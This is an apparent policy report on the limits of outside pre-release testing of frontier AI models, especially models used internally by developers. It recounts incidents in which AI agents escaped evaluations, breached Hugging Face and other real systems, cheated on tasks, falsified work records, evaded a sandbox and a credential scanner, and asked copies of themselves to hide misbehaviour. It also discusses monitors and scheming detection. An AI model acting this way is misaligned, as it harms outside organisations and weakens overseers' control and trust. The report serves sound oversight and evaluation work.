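A short testing period most obviously limits how many attempts testers can run. A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers need many attempts to estimate how often it succeeds, and a single attempt at a long task may take hours. Limits on use reduce the number of attempts further. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside evaluators of o3 had higher quotas than ordinary customers but still faced caps.

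An outside partner gave an early snapshot of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine learning problem and counted how many of the five main insights behind the solution it could rediscover. The model found four. Anthropic attributes the miss partly to the model's weak judgment about ideas and partly to the time limits, so we can't tell from this test whether it would have found the fifth insight with another week. The tasks take so many hours to run that the evaluation was "severely time constrained", and Anthropic treats the results as a lower bound on performance.

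Short windows also weaken elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability. A model may do badly because it lacks the skill, or because the tester hasn't found the right instructions and tools. Charnock and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones to the model, build the software it works through, or repeat failed runs. They rely instead on existing prompts and public benchmarks, which can reveal obvious weaknesses and give a rough idea of ability.

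If a rushed tester finds a dangerous ability, the ability is probably real, although Charnock and colleagues note that more time also helps testers catch overestimates. If the tester finds nothing, the rush could easily be the reason. A developer that cites a short test that found nothing as reassurance is therefore relying on the weaker kind of result.

Testers also need time to deal with unexpected results. When METR estimated how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the model exploited bugs in the tasks or used forbidden shortcuts so often that METR considered none of the estimates robust. Discarding the suspect attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't blame a lack of time for this, but a short testing window rules out follow-up such as repairing the tasks and running them again.

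Apollo received one checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January, with release due on 5 February. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected that the experiments it needed "would have taken a significant amount of time" to develop, and it gave no formal assessment. Withholding one was probably more useful to readers than a confident report based on a few days' work, but it meant the model was released without Apollo's assessment.

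Starting earlier creates a different problem, because developers keep training the model. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the 20 business days before release that the tested version no longer resembles the released one. Developers can give testers a second checkpoint partway through, as happened with Opus 4.6, but the testers must then decide which earlier results still hold.

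An outdated checkpoint is less of a drawback for studying internal use, because staff use early versions too, including the ones behind Mythos Preview's worst incidents inside Anthropic. Testing the snapshot in use in early March would have revealed little about the April product but a lot about what was running on the company's systems. Tests of the final checkpoint are more useful for understanding the released product than the versions staff used earlier.

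METR has acknowledged that most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet took place "in a single week" and that it did the work for its report on o3 and o4-mini in "only" three weeks.

More time alone would not let outside testers check for every problem. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR considers the possibility that training teaches later models to hide misbehaviour from the company's monitoring. METR calls this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm", because an evaluator would need deep access to internal systems.

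Better access can sometimes make up for a short testing period. Charnock and colleagues give the example of log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text. A tester can use them to estimate how often the model would give a certain answer without sampling hundreds of responses. But they point out that testers need extra time to use extra access, and that a large set of technical documents is little use to someone with four days to read it.

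### Why developers give late or short access

Outside testers get access late partly because of the rules developers set. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company by default gives assessors access to models "intended to be public or production-ready". It provides deeper access, such as helpful-only models, when an evaluation needs it, and it gave outside organisations early checkpoints of GPT-5. Under the default, though, assessors normally start when a product is nearly finished, and a model that staff use for research and nobody plans to sell wouldn't qualify without an exception.

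Security is another reason to limit outside testers' access. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators with detailed access could leak ways around a model's safeguards or work out parts of its design. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and evaluators who work for several companies might pass one developer's ideas to another. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, using accounts that expire automatically and, for the most sensitive material, having evaluators work on site.

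Outside testing also takes up the time of the developer's staff, who must set up accounts, answer questions and keep an unreleased model running for outsiders. A longer window adds to this work and may delay a release. Anthropic admitted that it gave UK AISI "fairly short notice" for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and asked for a "very rapid turnaround", according to the system card as miclchen quotes it. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint a dedicated liaison and use standard terms, so that the two sides don't spend the first days of a short window negotiating.

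A model's being unfinished is a poor reason to delay outside testing once the company's own staff rely on it, since they have already judged it ready for real work. The developer may still reasonably object to a public verdict on a half-trained system that will behave differently in a month, so early results should not be presented as a review of the final product. The developer could let testers report privately on the early version and publish only after release.

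The security argument is stronger, especially for models that are good at cyberattacks and have their safeguards switched off. But it mainly supports stricter testing conditions. It doesn't justify having testers start five weeks after staff, unless the developer needs those weeks to set up a safe environment.

OpenAI has sometimes asked outsiders to review its evidence instead of running their own tests. Before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss, it trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity to see how much harm a malicious user might achieve. Few outsiders have the computing infrastructure to repeat the experiment, so assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to some of their recommendations. This kind of review avoids some of the problems of a short testing window, but the assessors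 depend on experiments that the company chose and ran.

### Interruptions in the summer of 2026

The security problem became real in July and August 2026. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations on 23 July and later resumed them. In the days after 23 July, two evaluators discovered that models they were testing had reached real systems on the internet.

OpenAI (2026) described both cases in a post on 4 August. UK AISI started a cyber evaluation on 25 July in which agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag. The institute switched off the filters that block cyberattack requests, to measure the models' underlying ability. It also gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack but didn't explain how they could use the open internet.

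UK AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved models from another developer. In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that the other developer's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. That setup didn't work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server. Security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and UK AISI stopped the related evaluations and contained the activity within about an hour. UK AISI told OpenAI on 3 August.

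The other case involved Irregular, a company that tests models' cybersecurity skills for OpenAI. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake gave them access. The name of a fictional target matched a real web address, so a model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. The model also found and used login details for the site. Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and paused the evaluations.

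Both evaluators were using configurations with reduced safeguards. OpenAI responded by announcing a review of how it handles outside tests, including requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, isolation, login details, monitoring, and when to stop a test. Three days later, when it announced that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI said it would also recommend security controls to outside testers for higher-risk work. It didn't say whether testers who failed to adopt them would lose access.

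Stricter controls probably make outside testing safer, but they take time to set up. If testers receive the requirements on the same day as the model, an eight-day window could leave only five or six days of useful work. Testers would lose less time if the developer agreed on the environment with them in advance and kept it ready between models.

The same events may have given testers of Astra some extra time. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks to strengthen its protections. The delay gave outside testers more time only if the company let them use the model during those weeks, and it couldn't shorten the time that staff had the model before them.

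## What do published testing reports disclose about the version tested?

Outside testers' reports usually name the model, describe the test and give a score. To learn about internal use, a reader also needs to know whether the score applies to a version that staff were using. None of the four 2026 reports compared below gives the date of the tested checkpoint or describes how it differed from the versions used inside the company.

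To apply a result to internal use, a reader would need to know:

- which checkpoint the tester had, and when the developer saved it
- how it differed from the versions staff were using at the time, including their permissions and tools
- which safeguards were on during the test
- whether the tester could read the model's chain of thought
- what tools the model had, and how much computing it could use per attempt
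- how long the tester had access
- who had to approve the report before it came out

Testers often cap the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and a low cap can hide much of a model's ability. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), UK AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task on its narrow hacking tasks so that it could compare models over time, and acknowledged that this understates what the models can do. It allowed up to 100 million tokens on simulated attacks against whole networks, and thought that performance would probably still improve with more.

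A developer's staff can presumably spend more than that on a job they care about, at little cost. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later, harder UK AISI exercise in which GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra also solved the exercise in every completed run, but its median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

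Access to the chain of thought helps testers work out why a model did something, though the chain of thought may be becoming less reliable as evidence. In one of its own tests, OpenAI gave models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instructions 60.9% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. A model that can control its reasoning text this well might also be able to keep incriminating material out of it.

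### Two results under one name

UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports the model's results on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The attack runs from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

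A month later the institute had a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a second exercise aimed at industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier checkpoint had never finished that exercise. AISI concluded that later iterations of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates of what leading models can do.

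The rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would split the successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, and Epoch AI also describes the later version of Mythos Preview as "much stronger". The newer checkpoint was probably better, but ten attempts with each are too few to tell how much better.

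Other figures changed without explanation. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts when UK AISI first reported on it. The institute's May post gives 3 of 10. UK AISI may have tested a different checkpoint, run new attempts or changed the set-up, and each would have different implications for which version the score describes.

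The two versions of Mythos Preview also confused people who follow these results closely. Epoch AI distinguishes an "early" version, taken from an internal checkpoint, from the "April" version that Anthropic released to its partners. Some benchmark results came from the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, so some readers concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Epoch AI thinks they weren't necessarily wrong, because they were talking about a different version.

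Epoch AI adds that UK AISI tested the April version. This is presumably the newer checkpoint in the May post, but the institute doesn't date either checkpoint. If its first checkpoint was the early internal version, the score of 3 in 10 may better reflect what Anthropic's staff were using in March, and 6 in 10 what partners received. Staff may also have had the stronger version before anyone else. A reader who looks up "Mythos Preview" and takes the latest score can't tell these cases apart.

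The same problem affects comparisons between models. In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI warns that its figures for previously launched models may come from later versions than those it tested at launch. The "GPT-5.6 Sol" that OpenAI compared with Astra in September may therefore differ from the one METR tested for its June report.

### Four reports compared

The table applies the list to four reports. The second column draws on *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, a technical report by UK AISI researchers (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The last column covers only the part of OpenAI's system card about SecureBio's tests of Astra's biological abilities.

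| What a reader needs | AISI on Mythos Preview, April | Souly and colleagues on GPT-6 Astra, September | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI on SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and date | Not stated | Not stated | Final checkpoint; no date | Pre-release checkpoints; no dates |
| Difference from staff versions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
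| Safeguards | Not stated | Cyber safeguards off | Final checkpoint and a "railfree" version | Filters off for capability tests; one checkpoint helpful-only |
| Chain of thought | Not stated | Full access | Raw text | Not stated |
| Tools and budget | Up to 100 million tokens per network attack | Simulated tools; up to 200 turns | Standard agent software; no budget given | Time and computing limits on a design task; amounts not given |
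| Length of access | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Approval | Not stated | Not stated | OpenAI reviewed and approved | OpenAI's own publication |

UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview covers what an attacker could do with the model. The model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, but AISI notes that it had explicitly directed the model to attack and given it network access. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The report doesn't discuss Anthropic's own use of the model, which had already been going on for weeks. An engineer at Anthropic could infer from the report that the company's coding agent might be able to break into a weakly defended system, but not whether it would ever try to.

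The report on Astra addresses that question more directly. Souly and colleagues studied whether the model would attack outsiders while working on a hacking exercise. They generated 100 scenarios in which earlier attempts at the exercise had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Another model, usually Claude Opus 5, simulated everything the agent interacted with, so no real system was at risk. UK AISI ran each scenario five times.

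In the worst runs, Astra tried to reach its target through a supply-chain attack, by putting malicious code into an open-source project. Astra attempted this in 29% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6%, and GPT-5.5 in none, though GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Souly and colleagues treat these rates as lower bounds because some runs used up their budget while the model was stuck on an earlier step, such as creating a fake account.

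In another test, the instructions stated explicitly that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the ten scenarios that had most often led to out-of-scope behaviour in early testing, attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Much of the behaviour therefore depended on how the instructions defined the scope.

Astra's chain of thought made the findings much easier to interpret. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs and treated an automated reply as permission in 44%. In some of those runs, its reasoning showed that it had already identified the reply as automated. The reasoning also contained many remarks about whether the environment was real. Souly and colleagues think awareness of the simulation may have driven some of the attacks, which makes it harder to say how often Astra would attack in other settings. They still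 consider the behaviour concerning, partly because Astra sometimes attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

This test resembles one kind of internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of one of the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Souly and colleagues based their scenarios on recent incidents like this one. But the 29% figure doesn't estimate how often Astra misbehaves at OpenAI, because the scenarios were deliberately difficult, most staff use the model for other work, and UK AISI tested it without OpenAI's safeguards. The main text of the report doesn't describe how OpenAI's staff use Astra.

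METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol is the only one of the four in which an outside tester draws on information about internal use. Its main measurement was the time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it treated cheating:

- 11.3 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours
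- 71 hours if it discarded them, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours
- more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes

METR nevertheless judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Readers can check the trend, but METR's post doesn't include the benchmark scores.

OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use. In some, the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught such overt behaviour and that the company had reported it, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. Readers learn something from these incidents about the model's behaviour inside OpenAI that testing through an interface could not reveal. But OpenAI selected the incidents, and METR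 doesn't say in its post how many there were or how much internal work they came from. METR also received updated answers to a questionnaire from its pilot Frontier Risk Report, a separate project.

SecureBio's results are detailed but reveal less than they seem to about the versions staff use. The Astra checkpoint scored 57.8% on VCT, a test of practical virology knowledge, and 57.7% on a second version of it, the highest scores SecureBio had seen on either. It scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol on one other test and somewhat lower on another. OpenAI says these scores come from the ordinary pre-release checkpoint and exclude questions the model refused. The helpful-only version would answer some of the refused questions for an employee, but the scores don't measure how good those answers would be. SecureBio did use the helpful-only checkpoint for some longer tasks. When rebuilding biological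 AI models from published papers, that checkpoint reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's own tests, reported elsewhere in the card, provide more information about internal use than any of these outside results. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

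OpenAI also restored employees' coding sessions in an isolated copy of some of its systems and told Astra to commit sabotage while doing the assigned work, for example by disabling monitoring. A monitor built for this test, with access to everything the model wrote and did, caught nearly all successful sabotage. The company's production monitoring sometimes failed to give the sabotage top priority, the level that pages the security team. An outsider would learn a lot from repeating these two tests, but would need the employees' sessions and a copy of the systems.

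### The tester's report and the developer's summary

A developer's summary of outside testing usually appears at launch, when people are deciding whether to use the model, and it can include facts that a tester has no right to disclose. But the developer decides which findings to include and what to put next to them.

OpenAI wrote in the opening overview of Astra's card, on 3 September, that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra had gone out of scope more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both statements could be true, because the tests covered different situations. Souly and colleagues add that the UK AISI results in OpenAI's card came from early versions of the evaluation, in which the model was more likely to notice that it was in a simulation. UK AISI later made the simulation more realistic. A reader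 would need the later report to learn about the improved test, and the card to learn about OpenAI's much larger simulation of ordinary coding.

OpenAI's and UK AISI's accounts of UK AISI's security incident in July also differ, but for a more innocent reason. OpenAI described the two unsanctioned actions by its own model and attributed the others to a model from a developer it did not name. In later work on the incident, UK AISI named Anthropic's Mythos 5 and examined why it attempted a supply-chain attack. OpenAI had little reason to report on a competitor's model, so readers need UK AISI's account to learn about the whole incident.

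The public knows about some testing only through the developer. OpenAI's September 2025 post is still the fullest description of CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI gives the success rate of the attack CAISI developed, but not when CAISI had early access or which version it received.

### What OpenAI can stop a tester from publishing

METR explains the terms of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation at the top of its post and in a footnote. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post because the company had shared sensitive information. METR understood informally that the reviewers would check for confidential material and intellectual property, and would not judge its conclusions about safety. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review.

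The formal terms gave OpenAI more power than it seems to have used. METR could freely publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It still calls the arrangement an excellent step forward and supports trying such evaluations without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

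These terms affect findings about internal use more than findings about the product. Once a model is public, METR can measure its time horizon again and publish the result. But it can't get incident reports, monitoring records or questionnaire answers from a released product. As long as that material stays secret, OpenAI could prevent METR from publishing any conclusion that depends on it.

METR at least discloses this, so readers can take it into account. UK AISI's April and May posts on Mythos Preview don't mention whether Anthropic reviewed them, so readers can't tell from the posts whether Anthropic had no say in them or had a veto it never used.

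### How few American reports are public

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but very few reports are public. UK AISI's list of its posts up to October 2026 includes three joint assessments with its American counterpart. Two are from late 2024 and cover an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The third is a preliminary assessment, from July 2026, of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The list labels only the first two as pre-deployment evaluations, and both predate the American institute becoming CAISI.

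The list doesn't include reports that CAISI published alone, so three is a minimum. The comparison is also rough, since one report can cover several evaluations. Even so, the gap between three joint reports and more than 40 evaluations is wide, and it is unlikely to have narrowed since CAISI stopped making its evaluations public. For most of the unreleased models CAISI says it has tested, the public can't fill in any row of the table above.

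### Good reasons to withhold, and what they cover

Some of this secrecy is sensible. CAISI can test in classified environments, and describing its methods might reveal what the government knows about attacking computer systems or which weaknesses worry it most.

Publishing other details could help attackers a lot while adding almost nothing for readers. SecureBio tested whether Astra could help someone get dangerous genetic sequences past the checks meant to catch them, and one response received full credit on both criteria. OpenAI reports the score and SecureBio's doubts about whether the method would work in practice, but not the method. When Astra found two previously unknown software flaws during another test, OpenAI first reported them to the software's maintainers.

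Developers also have a reasonable concern about trade secrets, and would probably share less with testers who could publish everything. METR thinks it is valuable for developers to be able to share technical details with testers in confidence, and very reasonable for developers to check reports for accidental leaks.

These arguments apply mainly to methods, dangerous outputs and model design, and are much weaker for most of the list at the start of this section. A report can state whether safeguards were on, how many days the tester had and who approved the text without helping an attacker or a competitor. Checkpoint dates are slightly harder to disclose, because a series of them might show competitors how fast training is going. A developer could still label each checkpoint and say whether staff were using it. Anthropic has already published the day its staff started using Mythos Preview,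 so saying which of UK AISI's two checkpoints they had would reveal little more.

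## How can an internally used model miss every outside test?

A developer can use a model internally for months without any outsider testing it, and without breaking any agreement. The developer may never plan to release the model, or the release may be delayed. Staff may use a version that testers didn't get, or use the same version in conditions that no tester has reproduced. The model may also not meet the criteria that trigger a test.

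The cases that became public in 2026 illustrate most of these possibilities. They probably aren't a representative sample, since developers disclosed most of them. When California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### A model that nobody plans to release

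A model undergoes pre-release testing only if its developer plans to release it. OpenAI never planned to release the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face breach.

In July 2026 OpenAI was running an internal evaluation of its models' hacking skills, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. On 8 July it began launching tens of thousands of agents, each a running copy of a model with its own task and tools. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. But about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn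 how the evaluation's automated scorer worked.

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July, gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says the breach did not affect its own customers' data.

OpenAI's description of the models changed. On 21 July it blamed the breach on a combination of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". About a week later it called the unnamed model "an internal-only prototype", as Fortune (2026) noticed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had meanwhile told Fortune that the company had mentioned only two of the models involved. The August report attributes the breach to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model of comparable scale. OpenAI had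 trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and only a few staff used it, for internal research.

The public agreements with governments schedule tests relative to a model's release, so they set no deadline for OpenAI to hand over a prototype meant only for internal use. Someone who read "pre-release model" in July could reasonably have expected outside testers to get the model before launch.

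Outsiders had tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR had published its evaluation in June. It isn't publicly clear whether any outsider had tested the research model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, write that agents escaped developers' controls in recent incidents "before these systems had received meaningful independent scrutiny". They seem to use "these systems" to mean the monitoring and containment rather than the models. They also mention that METR has tested some internal models, so someone outside may have seen the research model even though no result was published.

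Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, came to OpenAI's offices after the breach but could not query the research model either. OpenAI had stopped all training and use of it on 25 July, four days before they arrived. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators had to work from records of what the model had done.

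Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July is harder to classify. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unnamed internal model breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* adds that the models reached real systems while interacting with third-party test environments. An outside company may therefore have built the test in which the internal model misbehaved. That could count as an outside test, or Anthropic may have run the company's test on its own machines without showing the company the model or the results. METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents in October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, so more may become public.

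### A release that slips while staff keep working

Suppose staff start using a model on 1 March, the developer plans to release it on 1 April, and testers will get access a week before release. Staff will then use the model for 24 days before any outside testing. If the release slips to 1 July and the testers' access slips with it, the gap grows to 115 days. Most of the period of internal use before release has then passed by the time testing starts, even though nobody decided to avoid testing.

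A long-running OpenAI model may be an example. In May 2026 the company announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) revealed on 20 July that a small group of staff had been using the model, that it had behaved in ways the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured, and that OpenAI had paused their access. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better in long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately.

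By 20 July the model was still unreleased, and staff had been using it again for several weeks. OpenAI didn't say whether or when it would release the model. Its post named no outside tester, although one may have had access. OpenAI describes both this model and the one in the Hugging Face breach as unusually persistent, but the post doesn't mention the breach or make clear whether the two models are related.

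One of the failures had effects outside OpenAI that the company could not undo. Staff had set the model a public challenge, to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The challenge's instructions asked for results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox (the closed environment it was meant to work in) and posted its results to GitHub. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other participants had already seen it, and several later records in the challenge cite it. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also used the posted method when another company tested it on the same challenge.

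In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, and the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. The model told the user what it was doing and why.

OpenAI attributes the gap partly to evaluations designed for models that work for shorter periods. Earlier models had given up when they met a restriction like the one on GitHub. An outside tester with similar evaluations would probably have missed the behaviour too. But even a three-day testing window is much longer than an hour, so a tester who gave the model a blocked task and let it keep trying could have seen something similar. The tester would have needed access to the model, which nobody was obliged to provide, and a reason to try that kind of task.

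Delaying a release doesn't always lead to more unexamined internal use. When OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, it also paused some internal work with the model and let UK AISI test it before release. The danger is greatest when a company delays a launch because it has doubts about the model but decides that those doubts don't apply to use by its own staff.

### A version that testers never received

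Testers may have examined a different version of a model from the one used internally, even if both versions have the same name. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview accounted for nearly all the significant incidents that Anthropic observed during internal use, but most of the published tests were of the final version.

OpenAI's response to the breach shows how hard it can be to keep track of versions. The technical report states that by 23 July staff had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down and its weights were locked. They then found another checkpoint from the family, which had little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. If a company needs six extra days to find every running version during an emergency, an outside tester is unlikely to be able to check that the checkpoint it is testing matches the one staff use.

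The report also describes a different internal-only model from the same family as Astra. On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents running on this model used material left behind by the earlier intrusion to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services, and from there gained extensive control over part of the company's cloud systems. OpenAI did not intend to release the model and says its post-training, the stage at which developers shape much of a model's behaviour, differed from Astra's. Tests of Astra may therefore reveal a fair amount about what the other model could do, but less about how it would behave.

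Reduced safeguards are a smaller gap. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the breach ran without the filters that customers face, but METR and UK AISI have both worked with versions whose safeguards were off. Governments also have a reason to ask for such versions, since they want to know what an attacker could do with a model. Testers seem less likely to get the half-finished checkpoints that researchers use every day, because someone preparing a report on a product has little interest in them.

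Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* adds that an employee could misuse an unrestricted version, for instance to help give the model's weights to a foreign government. Testing that version could measure how much it would help with such misuse, but not how many employees have access to it or whether anyone checks how they use it.

### The same model in different conditions

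Even a tester with the right checkpoint has to choose the settings in which to test it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, says it is very difficult to draw many conclusions from the results about anything beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel of Stanford University explains in the same article that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a system built around it, and then to many agents working together, because each step adds more things that can change the outcome.

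The number of agents matters for a simple statistical reason. If a model does something harmful with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose *p* is one in a thousand. A tester who makes 122 runs has about an 11% chance of seeing the behaviour, while a developer that makes 20,000 runs should expect to see it about 20 times. Both could be using the same checkpoint and tools, and the tester could honestly report that nothing went wrong.

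In the Hugging Face breach, the runs influenced one another. Once one agent had found a way to communicate, others discovered the messages, copied its methods and divided up the work. METR found that some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group, and that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. One agent coordinated hundreds of others. A test with a single agent would have missed this group behavior, however long the test ran.

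Internal use is also growing quickly. Transformer reports that OpenAI increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. A test environment that roughly matched the company's practice in January might have been badly out of date by July.

Testers can try to imitate internal conditions. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes one attempt to simulate how models inside AI companies might behave while helping with safety research. The institute has worked on this with Anthropic. The simulation is much closer to internal use than a set of hacking puzzles, and testers can run it without access to the company's real systems. But it is only as realistic as the testers' knowledge of what staff let the model do. A model that recognises the simulation may also behave better in it than in real use.

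### A model that triggers no test

The American arrangements focus on national security and cyber capability, so testers might take little interest in a model that is extremely useful for designing its successor but only moderately good at hacking. A national security test would also be unlikely to check whether a model posts research results on GitHub against instructions, although a tendency to disregard instructions matters a great deal inside a company.

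This possibility remains mostly theoretical. The research model in the Hugging Face breach was almost certainly skilled enough to meet a cyber threshold, but OpenAI was still measuring its hacking ability when the agents escaped. A developer usually has to run a model to find out whether it is dangerous enough to qualify for a test, and in this case the measurement led to the harm. The government didn't finish its framework for covered models until August, so OpenAI could not have used it anyway.

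The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* similarly questions whether European incident-reporting rules cover the model that did most of the work in the breach.

### Could a test of the final checkpoint have caught it?

Apollo Research argues that testing only the final checkpoint may not be enough to detect scheming. By its account, a scheming model escapes detection only if it hides its actions competently and its reasoning is also obscured. An intermediate checkpoint might reveal evidence that the final one does not, presumably because a model with less training is worse at concealment. Apollo acknowledges that the argument depends on scheming being substantially easier to detect during training. A model might also scheme undetectably at every stage, in which case neither kind of test would work.

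That is a general argument, not a finding about the Hugging Face breach. On the breach itself, there is only a second-hand report. TecnoAndroid's Italian article *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that many researchers in the field, including Apollo's, believe such an episode could have been avoided if outside observers had been permanently present to follow the company's safety tests. Combining the two would give the claim that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the breach but continuous observation might have.

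The claim is correct in one fairly trivial sense, because OpenAI had no plan to release the research model and so was never going to give outsiders a final checkpoint before release. This is a problem with when tests take place, and it doesn't show what a test would have found.

The training history supports the claim better. In May, agents in OpenAI's training runs began leaving messages for one another on a shared server, and by the end of the month some had reached the internet without permission. The research model was trained while agents had this unintended access. The Next Web reports that OpenAI also found that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment. Someone watching those runs in June could have seen the behaviour develop and perhaps worked out why. A tester who received only the finished model would have had to guess that it might look for other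 agents, and then build a test that included them.

But the agents weren't very good at hiding, at least not in the way Apollo's argument requires. METR read their raw chains of thought, in which agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and explained why they were joining anyway. They also tried to falsify the records of their work, and succeeded in places in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. They were apparently trying to get a passing score on a test, a much narrower goal than the ambitious ones in Apollo's argument. Testers examining a finished checkpoint would have a good chance of detecting a model that explains its misconduct this openly, provided they create a situation that provokes the misconduct.

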